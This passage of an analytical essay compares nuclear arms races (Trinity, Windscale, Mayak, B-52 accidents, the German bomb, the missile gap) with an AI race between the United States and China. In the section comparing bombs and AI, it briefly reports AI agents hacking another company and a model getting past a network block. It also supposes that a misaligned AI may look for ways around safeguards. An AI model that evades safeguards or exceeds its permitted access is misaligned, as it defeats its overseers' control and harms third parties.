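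The calculations barely delayed the project, because a few theorists could do them while everyone else went on building the bomb. The fear may even have helped the project. A speaker on Web of Stories, apparently Teller, recalls that Compton treated it as one of the main arguments for setting up a separate laboratory.

Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, has compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, saying its scientists tested the bomb even though they thought it might ignite the atmosphere. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* rightly objects that the scientists had ruled this out before the test. The episode is evidence that people in a hurry will investigate a danger when doing so takes little time or effort, but nobody knows what the scientists would have done if they had found a one in a hundred chance of igniting the atmosphere.

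### Making plutonium in a hurry

The race did more harm in the factories that made material for bombs. Britain built two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs, and started them in 1950 and 1951. By the mid-1950s the government also wanted to develop a hydrogen bomb and test it before an international ban could prevent it.

Managers therefore used the reactors for work that their designers had not planned for. They loaded the reactors with lithium to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen used in thermonuclear weapons. The fuel cans had metal fins that helped to cool the fuel, but managers trimmed them because the metal absorbed neutrons needed for production.

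The reactors had another weakness. Energy built up in their graphite cores, and operators had to release it from time to time by heating them. During one of these releases in October 1957, the operators thought the core was cooling too soon and heated it again. Their instruments were not in the hottest parts of the core. On 10 October they discovered that fuel was burning, and the next day they put the fire out with water.

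One estimate attributes about 100 cancer deaths to the fire, although later health studies suggest fewer. The fire would have done much more harm without the filters at the top of the chimneys. John Cockcroft, who headed Britain's atomic research centre, insisted on adding them after construction had begun, and sceptics called them Cockcroft's Folly. They caught most of the radioactive dust, but iodine vapour escaped and the authorities had to destroy milk from farms over some 500 square kilometres.

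Britain got what it was hurrying for. It successfully tested a hydrogen bomb four weeks after the fire, and in July 1958 it signed an agreement restoring nuclear cooperation with the United States. It is unclear how much time the changes to the fuel saved, and they may have saved none, because the fire closed both reactors for good.

The Soviet Union took much larger risks at Mayak, its first plutonium plant, in the Urals. Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief, oversaw the bomb project. In early 1949, corroded tubes forced engineers to shut down the plant's only reactor. They had too little uranium to replace the fuel, so workers pulled out the irradiated pieces by hand for reuse and received heavy doses of radiation. This got the reactor running again within weeks, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August.

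From 1949 the plant also poured highly radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream used for drinking water. About 28,000 people lived along the river, and the authorities later moved some 7,500 of them. By then the plant had begun sending its waste to a lake and storage tanks.

On 29 September 1957, eleven days before workers discovered the Windscale fire, one of those tanks exploded. Its cooling system had failed, nobody had repaired it, and the waste had dried out and heated up. About 10,000 people had to leave their homes, some of them more than a year later. By then the Soviet Union had had atomic bombs for eight years, so the explosion is better evidence of neglect in a secret plant than of a rush to finish first.

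The American plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, also worked under wartime pressure, but it put its most radioactive waste into underground tanks from the start. Many of those tanks later leaked, but Hanford's managers did not send that waste down the Columbia River as Mayak's sent theirs down the Techa. In the models of Stafford and colleagues, a hostile state that is slightly behind can be the most reckless, and the Soviet Union was behind. It was also a dictatorship, where engineers feared for their lives if they failed and villagers could not complain. Comparing the two plants can't show how much of the difference came from being behind and how much from dictatorship.

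### Bombers in the air

The Cold War race was partly about response time. American planners feared that a surprise Soviet attack would destroy their bombers on the ground. In 1961, the US Strategic Air Command began keeping up to a dozen B-52s armed with thermonuclear bombs in the air at all times. This saved the minutes that crews would otherwise need to take off.

Military commanders knew that aircraft carrying nuclear weapons could crash. In January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs, one of which went through most of the steps towards detonation. A safety engineer at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

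On 17 January 1966, a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs collided with its refuelling plane over Palomares, in southern Spain. Seven airmen died. Three of the bombs fell on land, where the conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over the fields. The fourth lay on the seabed for almost three months. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to end such flights, since missiles in silos and submarines could by then survive an attack. Military leaders objected, and a smaller number of flights continued.

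Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a fire broke out in a B-52 near the American base at Thule, in Greenland. One crew member died, and the bomber crashed onto the sea ice. The conventional explosives in all four of its bombs detonated. The United States then stopped flying nuclear weapons on airborne alert.

The flights were partly justified in 1961, when the United States had few missiles that could survive a first strike. By 1966 the benefit had shrunk and the danger was plain, but the flights ended only after another crash. In a race, a precaution against the enemy can continue after it is no longer needed, because the commanders who run it are responsible for deterring an attack, while other people bear most of the risk of an accident.

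### Locks, switches and safer explosives

Weapons laboratories also made bombs safer during the race. A plutonium bomb works only if the explosives around its core squeeze it evenly. Designers learned to build "one-point safe" weapons. Under the American standard, an explosion starting at a single point had to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. At Palomares and Thule, the explosives in six bombs went off without any nuclear yield.

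In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that neither an ally nor a rogue officer could use them without authorization. Later designs also protected against fire, which could melt insulation and send current along unexpected paths. In these designs, "strong links" keep the firing circuit disconnected until a distinctive signal arrives, and "weak links" fail early in a fire, disabling the bomb before the strong links can fail.

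Britain turned down an American warhead for its Polaris missiles because its safety authorities considered the design unsafe in several respects. Britain developed its own, safer trigger, and the missiles still entered service in 1968.

These are counterexamples to the claim that racers always cut safety. Many of the devices added expense rather than delay, and several made the weapons more useful, since a government can station a locked bomb abroad with less fear of losing control of it. But designers found it harder to get a safety measure accepted when it reduced performance. Insensitive high explosive is much less likely to detonate in a crash or fire, but it weighs more for the same effect. The US Navy chose the older explosive for the W88 warhead in the 1980s so that its Trident missile could carry more warheads or fly further.

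The United States was also slow to adopt these devices. Its first weapon with strong and weak links entered the arsenal in 1977, more than 30 years after its first nuclear weapons, and some older designs stayed in service without them into the 1990s. Caughley cites the view, drawn from India and Pakistan, that the early stages of a nuclear build-up are the most dangerous. The history of these devices supports that view, because the early weapons lacked them.

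### Reliable organisations or lucky ones

No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared two theories to ask whether good management or luck explained this. Researchers led by Todd La Porte at Berkeley had studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids, and found that some organisations run dangerous technology with very few failures. These organisations train constantly, keep backups for critical parts and learn from mistakes, and their leaders put safety first. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that serious accidents are "normal" in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and whose failures spread too quickly for anyone to step in.

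Sagan expected the safety record of the nuclear forces to support the optimists, because the forces had money, discipline and every reason to be careful. But in the records of the Cuban missile crisis he found one close call after another. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm was wrongly wired and sent pilots running to interceptors armed with nuclear missiles. An officer stopped them on the runway.

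Sagan's most original point was that a backup can create a new danger. The B-52 that crashed near Thule had been monitoring the base's early-warning radar so that, if commanders lost contact with the radar, they would know whether the Soviets had destroyed it. If one of the plane's bombs had produced a nuclear explosion at the base, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the plane, just as they would in a real attack. Sagan found little sign that the planners had considered this.

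La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man, because the Berkeley group had described what unusually reliable organisations do and had never promised that they could avoid accidents forever. His reply is fair and narrows the disagreement. La Porte's list is still useful to anyone trying to make an organisation safer. Sagan's evidence is a reason not to treat a clean record as proof of safety, particularly when the organisation hides its mistakes from outsiders and sometimes from itself.

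A simple calculation supports Sagan's caution. In 1981 the US Defense Department listed 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons since 1950. If each had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all 32 without one would still have been about 5%:

(1 − 0.09)³² ≈ 0.05

The clean record makes a risk much above 9% per accident unlikely, but it fits easily with a risk of 1%. Some of the bombs in early accidents had no nuclear core, so fewer of the accidents could have caused a nuclear explosion, and the record is even less reassuring. The design tests of one-point safety are much better evidence than the absence of disasters.

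### What secrecy and survival hide

Some of this history stayed secret for decades, often because it would have embarrassed a government as well as helped an enemy.

| Event or document | Date | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| LA-602, on igniting the atmosphere | 1946 | 1973 |
| Full official report on the Windscale fire | 1957 | 1988 |
| Mayak tank explosion | 1957 | 1976 by an exile, 1989 by the Soviet government |
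| Sandia engineer's memo on the Goldsboro bomb | 1969 | 2013 |

Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, published only a summary of the Windscale report because he feared that the full version would damage his effort to regain American nuclear cooperation. The CIA learned of an accident at Mayak within a few years and also kept quiet about it. Reactor and waste engineers elsewhere therefore lost the chance to learn from these failures. La Porte's group considered such learning one of the important conditions.

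When secrecy hides accidents, it makes a race look safer than it was. It can also make a race look more reckless, since historians rarely study the files on tests that were quietly postponed. The cases here are famous because something went wrong or nearly did, so we can't use them to estimate how often racing leads to accidents. For that we would need to compare weapons races with similar work done without a race. Civil nuclear power has also had bad accidents, including Three Mile Island and Fukushima, so it would be wrong to blame every failure in a weapons plant on the arms race.

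Survival distorts the record in a different way. Historians would survive an accidental nuclear explosion that destroyed a city, so the absence of such explosions is some evidence about the risk. But nobody would be left to record the ignition of the atmosphere. People who look back on a gamble with extinction will always find that it came out well, even if the odds were terrible. The fact that the atmosphere did not ignite in 1945 is therefore poor evidence that the decision was sound, and anyone judging it has to look at the physics the scientists had at the time.

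### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison with weapons races holds best for how organisations behave. OpenAI extended its monitoring after its agents hacked another company, much as the United States cut back its airborne alert after Palomares and ended it after Thule. If engineers at an AI developer skip a slow check to meet a deadline and nothing goes wrong, they can also gradually weaken a safeguard without anyone deciding to, as the gun crews did before Jutland. Cockcroft's filters suggest that someone with authority has to insist on a precaution while others still think it is a waste.

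The machines themselves are less alike. A bomb has no goals, doesn't act on its own and can't learn that a lock is in its way, so the one at Goldsboro couldn't try to get past its switch. Most faults in a nuclear weapon also make it less likely to explode, because a nuclear explosion needs such exact conditions. An AI system pursuing the wrong goal may work perfectly in every other respect, and it may look for a way around a safeguard. OpenAI's model got past a network block in September 2026.

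AI can also be copied, unlike a warhead, which takes rare material to build and stays in the custody of a government that can recall it for repairs. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall the copies or make their owners install a fix. But copying is an advantage when the developer keeps control of the model, because it can then correct a flaw in every copy within hours, whereas the United States needed decades to replace its less safe warheads.

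PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Max Tegmark and three of his students proposed that companies calculate the chance of losing control of an advanced system before releasing it. Requiring this calculation would at least force companies to state their assumptions. But AI has no equations like those in LA-602, which let Konopinski and his colleagues overstate every danger and still reach a reassuring answer. An AI developer that overstated every uncertain danger would usually have to conclude that it could not rule out disaster.

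Häggström notes that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 also ended its discussion of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources with a call for further research. OpenAI released GPT-4 anyway, in 2023. The report's call resembles the one in LA-602, but the evidence behind it was different. Konopinski and his colleagues asked for more work after showing that even their most pessimistic assumptions did not lead to a fire. OpenAI's testers had tried a limited set of tasks and found that the model probably could not yet do them. That is useful evidence about GPT-4, but it does not establish a limit on what a later model might do.

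## Whether the rival is really racing

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs accepted the dangers because they mistakenly believed Germany was building them too. Fifteen years later, American analysts wrongly believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. Both groups relied on the race argument's first premise, that a rival is racing and could get the technology first.

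### The German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years because he feared where it would lead. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Germany still had Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists, and many people thought it might be as much as two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that he and Szilárd had prepared. It warned that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

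The German army took over uranium research that year. A talk Heisenberg gave to officials shows that by February 1942 he understood how to obtain the material for a bomb. Heisenberg and Cassidy (1995) published the talk in *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*.

Werner Heisenberg was sceptical about building an atomic bomb when he met Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, in June 1942. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* says Germany gave up the idea after that meeting, because a bomb would have taken three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the materials and workers. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, adds that Heisenberg could not rule out a chain reaction igniting the atmosphere. Belfield says Hitler made the decision, but that may be too simple. Speer was reluctant to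 raise the bomb with Hitler, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and it is doubtful that anyone ever asked Hitler to approve a full programme. Germany continued modest research into reactors.

That same month, Arthur Compton warned Washington that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bombs would be ready. He had no intelligence about their work and assumed that equally capable physicists would reach the same conclusion. But the Germans had decided that nobody could build a bomb in time. When interned German physicists heard about Hiroshima in 1945, Heisenberg at first suggested that some American dilettante had made up the story, according to *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013).

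The Manhattan Project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost almost $2 billion. Evidence that it had no rival emerged slowly. British intelligence had a spy in a German scientific publishing house, could follow Heisenberg's movements, and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. By the end of 1943, it had concluded that the German programme was not serious. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) dates the discovery to as early as the summer of 1943 and says the Americans did not accept what little the British told them.

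General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he could not rely on the British conclusion while a German bomb remained a definite possibility. In June 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was already speaking of the race in the past tense to congressmen. In November the scientific head of Alsos, an intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves was not fully satisfied until the spring of 1945.

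Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, asked to leave the project because it had become evident, late in 1944, that the Germans had abandoned theirs. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He had doubted from the start that his work there was justified, but he could not rule out that Germany would find a shortcut, as he recalled in a passage quoted by Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*. In March 1944 Groves shocked him by saying over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, but according to The New York Review of Books, that was not why he left.

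*Rotblat Account* describes why other scientists stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. Security officers accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He disproved this, but they still forbade him to discuss why he was leaving, so he could not try to persuade others to leave too.

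### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. The first American ICBM tests had failed. In November a committee advising President Eisenhower produced the Gaither Report, which warned of a missile gap.

Daniel Ellsberg was then a young analyst at RAND, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force. He later recalled that by the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs, possibly by 1959 and almost certainly by 1961, with thousands to follow. Such a force could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks, and he and a colleague didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect it.

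In 1961 a new intelligence estimate ended the scare. As Ellsberg remembered it, the estimate was that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at one site, against about 40 American ones. A declassified estimate from that September gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, which is still far below the forecasts.

| Feared gap | What Americans expected | What the rival had | What the United States built |
|---|---|---|---|
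| German bomb | A bomb as early as 1943 | Small-scale reactor research | The first atomic bombs, by 1945 |
| Bomber gap | Hundreds of long-range bombers in the mid-1950s | About 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 | More than 2,500 bombers |
| Missile gap | Several hundred ICBMs by 1961 | Four, by Ellsberg's account | About 40 ICBMs by 1961 and 1,054 by 1967 |

The new figure of four missiles also changed Ellsberg's view of Soviet aims. He had assumed that the Soviet Union was bent on world conquest, as Hitler had been. The years from 1959 to 1962 were the only time when a crash programme might have let Moscow disarm the United States with a first strike, but Nikita Khrushchev had chosen not to build the missiles, despite boasting of turning them out "like sausages". Ellsberg later wrote that he and his colleagues had worked "conscientiously, obsessively, on a wrong problem".

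The US Army and Navy had doubted the forecasts, but the government sidelined their objections. It also classified the 1961 estimate above top secret, so few people learned how wrong the earlier forecasts had been. The American missile programme continued despite the new estimate.

### What the two mistakes can teach

Belfield draws three lessons for people working on AI. They should make sure that they are really in a race, be wary when others insist on secrecy, and remember that a crash programme needs their help. He imagines researchers becoming convinced that China has at least a one-in-ten chance of reaching AGI first, and then backing an American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, a share now equal to about $125 billion. If China were not racing, the new project would mainly make the danger arrive sooner.

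He thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and the missile scare ICBMs by about five years. Nobody can test the first figure. He argues that the United States would have found such spending hard to justify after the war, and that the Soviet Union caught up within four years only through espionage. But the Cold War might have led to a crash programme anyway.

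Commenters on Belfield's essay objected that he was judging with hindsight, since in 1939 it was quite possible that Hitler would get the bomb first, which would have been terrible. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to start. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) says they were surely right in 1942, given what little they knew.

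The formula for the largest justified risk can be extended to cover doubt about whether the rival is racing. Let a be the chance that it is. If it isn't, the side will finish first anyway, and a cut in safety only adds danger. The limit becomes

a × g[(1 − r) − (1 − r′)L] / [a(p + g) + (1 − a)]

In the worked example, cutting safety raises the side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, and the initial risk is 10% whoever wins.

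| Chance that the rival is racing | Limit if L is 0.5 | Limit if L is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.5 points | 15 points |
| 50% | 2.8 points | 5.6 points |
| 10% | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |

The limit on acceptable risk falls faster than the chance that the rival is racing, because a side with no rival always finishes first and so always bears the risk it added. Someone who thought a Nazi victory as bad as catastrophe (an L of 0) could accept a large risk if there was an even chance that Germany was racing. Once that chance had fallen to 10%, they could accept less than one percentage point. On this reasoning, the scientists could have been right to start in 1942 but wrong to use the same justification for continuing in 1945.

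Another commenter objected that Belfield had picked two cases that suited his argument. There are counterexamples, such as the Soviet Union, which really was working hard on a bomb after 1945 and built one in four years. Belfield notes that the United States had expected it to take a decade. In reply to the objection, he says he never claimed mistaken races are more common than real ones. He wanted to give people a memorable story so they would check whether a race was real before joining it.

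Nobody seems to have counted how often states imagine arms races that aren't happening and how often they miss real ones. There are reasons to expect exaggeration, because armed forces get larger budgets when the enemy looks stronger, and officials usually get more blame for missing a threat than for inventing one.

### Whether rivals respond to each other

A state could also be wrong about why its rival is building. The standard view among critics of arms races is the spiral model, which the political scientists Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser set out. In this model, one state arms to protect itself, and its neighbour sees the new weapons, fears an attack and arms too. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up poorer and less safe, even though neither wants a war.

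Matthew Kroenig argues in the Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022) that nuclear powers have seldom raced each other since the Cold War. Some do not want to match their rivals. China did not for decades, and France sought only enough weapons to deter a Soviet attack. Others lack the money or organisation to keep up. States also build for their own reasons. The United States is replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers because they are wearing out, and would have to do so whatever Russia and China did. Kroenig allows a partial exception for shorter-range weapons. He adds that if a rival is aggressive, building up can deter it and may keep the peace.

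Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, makes the related point that rivals often do not reciprocate restraint. Britain cut back its warship building early in the twentieth century, and Germany increased its own. The United States capped its ICBMs and gave up most missile defences under a 1972 treaty, but the Soviet stockpile then grew sharply. Trachtenberg had recently left a senior post at the Pentagon and was defending the Trump administration against the charge that it was starting an arms race.

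Government research during the Cold War gives these critics some support. Costlow and colleagues describe a classified RAND study, finished in 1973, which found that the superpowers responded to each other slowly and only occasionally. An official history completed in 1981 found that neither side simply imitated the other.

These studies are good evidence against an automatic spiral, but much weaker evidence that rivals ignore each other, because rivals may respond slowly or selectively. The missile gap would also be easy to miss in a comparison of arsenals, since the United States was reacting to missiles that did not exist. Britain's experience is ambiguous too, because its launch of the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906 had made older battleships obsolete and led Germany to build similar ships.

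The findings of Kroenig and Trachtenberg partly support the race argument and partly undermine it. If states build mainly for domestic reasons, a developer's restraint is less likely to bring about its rival's restraint, as the argument's fourth premise claims. But a rival's new data centres would then be poor evidence that it is racing, since it might be building them for its own economy. American haste would also be less likely to provoke China, which weakens critics' warning that it will.

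### What China appears to be doing

Outsiders have to infer the Chinese leadership's intentions from what China says and does. Its stated policy is ambitious but does not set out a rush to superintelligence. A 2017 government plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 dealt mostly with getting businesses, public services and scientists to use AI, and set targets for adoption.

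China's announced spending is large but falls short of a Manhattan Project. A project on that scale, at 0.4% of Chinese GDP, would cost about $75 billion a year. In May 2024 China announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry (Werner 2024, *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*), but the fund will spend that money over many years and on chips of every kind. In 2025 the Chinese technology company Alibaba promised about $53 billion over three years for computing and AI, while Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single year.

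The evidence from chips is harder to interpret. By Alexander's count, the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China in 2025, so China may be trailing because it can't get enough chips, whether or not it wants to race. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips held his company back more than money did. But in 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let them have. A government trying to reach AGI as soon as possible would probably have taken every chip it could get. Discouraging these purchases makes more sense for a government that wants to build up its own chip makers.

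Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their best models, whereas a state seeking a decisive strategic advantage would want to keep those weights secret. Rendall and colleagues note that neither country has yet imposed secrecy or controls like those of the nuclear arms race. But a company that is behind may publish weights just to win users, and could stop as soon as it takes the lead. There are also some signs of tighter control. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States.

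Chinese officials have spoken publicly about losing control of AI. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that you can't step on the accelerator with confidence if the brakes don't work. An official Chinese safety framework lists loss of human control over AI as a future risk, and in September 2026 Beijing agreed to a dialogue with Washington on advanced AI. But China is behind and so has an interest in asking everyone to slow down, which makes these remarks weaker evidence of whether China is racing than what it builds and buys.

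Evidence of this kind leads Rendall and colleagues to doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI at Cambridge and considers the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think some of these actors believe the story, while others may be exaggerating it. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain when a government fears falling behind.

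Others do think China is racing to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, a member of the congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, told Reuters so in November 2024. Aschenbrenner was more careful and said only that a Chinese effort should be expected. The best evidence for their side comes from Chinese companies. DeepSeek has said from the start that it wants to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive described a path to artificial superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

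The two camps are partly talking about different racers: the Chinese state and Chinese companies. As of late 2026, there is little public evidence of a Chinese state project to reach superintelligence first, but there is good evidence that several Chinese companies want to build it. Even if there is no such state project, that is only mildly reassuring, because American companies have raced each other without one.

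A country can also take the lead without racing. If Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind, as Amodei estimates, and keep going at their present speed, they would overtake an American industry that stopped for two years but not one that paused for six weeks. Supporters of racing can therefore argue against a long unilateral halt even if China isn't racing, but their argument against short delays requires that China is racing or that the American lead is much smaller.

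### How talk of a race can start one

Werner describes how the American story of a race with China could come true. AI companies tell Washington that whoever leads in AI will gain a permanent advantage, partly because fear of China is one of the few things that reliably win support from both parties. Officials in Beijing hear this too, and if they believe it, they have to expect permanent subordination. They can respond by trying to catch up or by trying to stop the Americans. China could steal model weights, disrupt the production of advanced chips or move against Taiwan, any of which would seem to confirm the American story.

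Werner counts American chip export controls as part of the same loop, and says China replied in part by limiting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. She also presents China's $47.5 billion chip fund as retaliation. But it was the third such fund in ten years, and the first was set up in 2014, long before the American controls on advanced chips. American policy may have added to a plan that China already had, much as Kroenig would expect.

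A state can start a weapons programme because of a false belief about a rival. Belfield gives the Soviet biological weapons programme as an example. President Nixon announced the end of the American programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Partly for that reason, the Soviet Union broke the treaty and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

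Secrecy can give the same impression. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb, and he was right. If American AI laboratories stopped publishing in order to keep their methods from China, Chinese officials might well draw a similar conclusion.

Bluffing is easier in AI than it was with missiles. Satellites could eventually count Soviet launch sites, but a government can make claims about software that outsiders can't examine. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that one country might fake an advance and lead others to spend heavily to copy something that doesn't work. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles similarly led the United States to spend heavily, which left him facing a much larger American force.

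Staying silent about a real race would also be a mistake. Werner accepts that companies could reasonably raise the alarm if China were fully committed to racing and the United States were lagging, but judging by the public tests available in 2024, she thought China was about a year behind. Officials could warn of a possible race without saying that China has already started one. That would give China less reason to start.

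### What should change a decision

Belfield suggests watching for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, and tracking government spending and the location and use of large stocks of chips. In China's case, the most worrying combination would be a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, companies handing over their chips to it, and developers no longer releasing their best models publicly. Any one of these could have an ordinary explanation. For example, a company might stop publishing weights because it wanted to charge for its model.

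Officials should decide beforehand what would count as evidence against a race. Groves would not dismiss the threat of a German bomb until he could rule it out, and almost no intelligence could have met that standard before Germany surrendered. He had reason to be strict, because wrongly dismissing the threat could have meant an atomic bomb on London. But he didn't apply the same standard to the opposite mistake, so the Manhattan Project could continue without proof that Germany was racing.

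A fairer rule would require stronger evidence that a rival is racing before a developer takes a more dangerous step. Protecting model weights from theft is worthwhile whether or not China is racing, so a developer can do it immediately. Dropping a safety test requires stronger evidence because it adds danger even if there is no race. In the worked example with L at 0.5, adding three points of risk requires a slightly better than 50% chance that the rival is racing, and adding five points requires about a 75% chance.

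The decision also needs a date for review, because a crash programme soon acquires other purposes. The American bomb project began as a defence against Germany, and by 1945 it had become a way to end the war with Japan. The missile programme continued after fears of a missile gap had ended. An AI project begun to compete with China could likewise continue for revenue, prestige or the staff's curiosity. The people running the project will find it easy to keep believing in the race, so analysts with no stake in it should review the intelligence. Staff should be free to hear the analysts' findings, and to resign and say why.

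## What a technological lead gives a state

Even if a rival is racing, winning is worth a great risk only if the winner can turn its lead into lasting power. A new technology can make a state more powerful in several ways. It can help the state win battles, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. It can make the state rich enough to afford larger armed forces. Or it can give the state control over something others need.

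Advanced chips are the clearest current example of such control. American companies such as Nvidia design most of the chips used for AI, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage suggests making access to the next generation of chips conditional on meeting safety standards. But using this power gives the target a reason to find another supplier, and Brundage expects that China may make a larger share of the world's chips over time. The target may also be able to withhold goods that the other state needs. When China restricted exports of rare-earth metals in 2025, Washington eased some of its own controls to restore supplies.

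Leads last longest when they depend on factories and experience. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and ASML's chipmaking machines, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Knowledge of how to build AI models spreads much faster. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own. The American lead in chips may therefore outlast any lead in models, and skipping safety tests does not protect the lead in chips.

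### Inventing a technology and using it well

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs enough money and an armed force that can reorganise itself around the innovation. Money is less of an obstacle when the technology has civilian uses, because companies then pay for much of its development. Reorganisation is easier for forces that experiment and don't define their job too narrowly. Any rich state can copy an innovation that is expensive but requires little reorganisation. The advantage lasts longer when the innovation requires deep changes that few states can manage.

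Britain finished the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918. But many of its admirals expected aircraft mainly to scout for battleships and help them aim, and for most of the next two decades the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's planes. The American and Japanese navies learned to use carriers as an independent striking force, and by 1941 both had overtaken Britain.

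In a 2018 article, Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a single weapon. If companies develop most AI for civilian customers, it should spread quickly, and the first state to get it will struggle to stay ahead. Armed forces that reorganise well could still gain a great deal. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist who also contributed to the Perry World House volume, points out that a state with a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm would still need factories to build it, and would then have to make thousands of decisions about how its military should use it.

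Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers matter more to a country's rise than dominating the newest industry and collecting the profits, which is a common explanation. These technologies raise productivity over decades, as ordinary businesses learn to use them. The country with the most people trained to adapt such a technology to ordinary work benefits most, even if the technology was invented elsewhere.

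In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other advanced chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, which spread from American gun factories to the makers of sewing machines and bicycles. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, Ding argues, because American businesses made wider use of computers.

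Ding relies on three industrial revolutions, which are too few to rule out other explanations, such as the size of the American market or the collapse of Japanese share and property prices. If he is right, China's plan to get ordinary businesses using AI could add more to its power than having the world's best model, and a six-week delay to an American model would hardly matter. His argument would be weaker for an AI system that could do the adapting itself. Such a system might redesign a factory and write its software without many trained engineers, and so spread in years instead of decades.

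### The American nuclear monopoly

Only the United States had nuclear weapons between July 1945 and August 1949. This monopoly is the best historical test of what a technological lead can do, because no state has had a greater advantage in such an important weapon.

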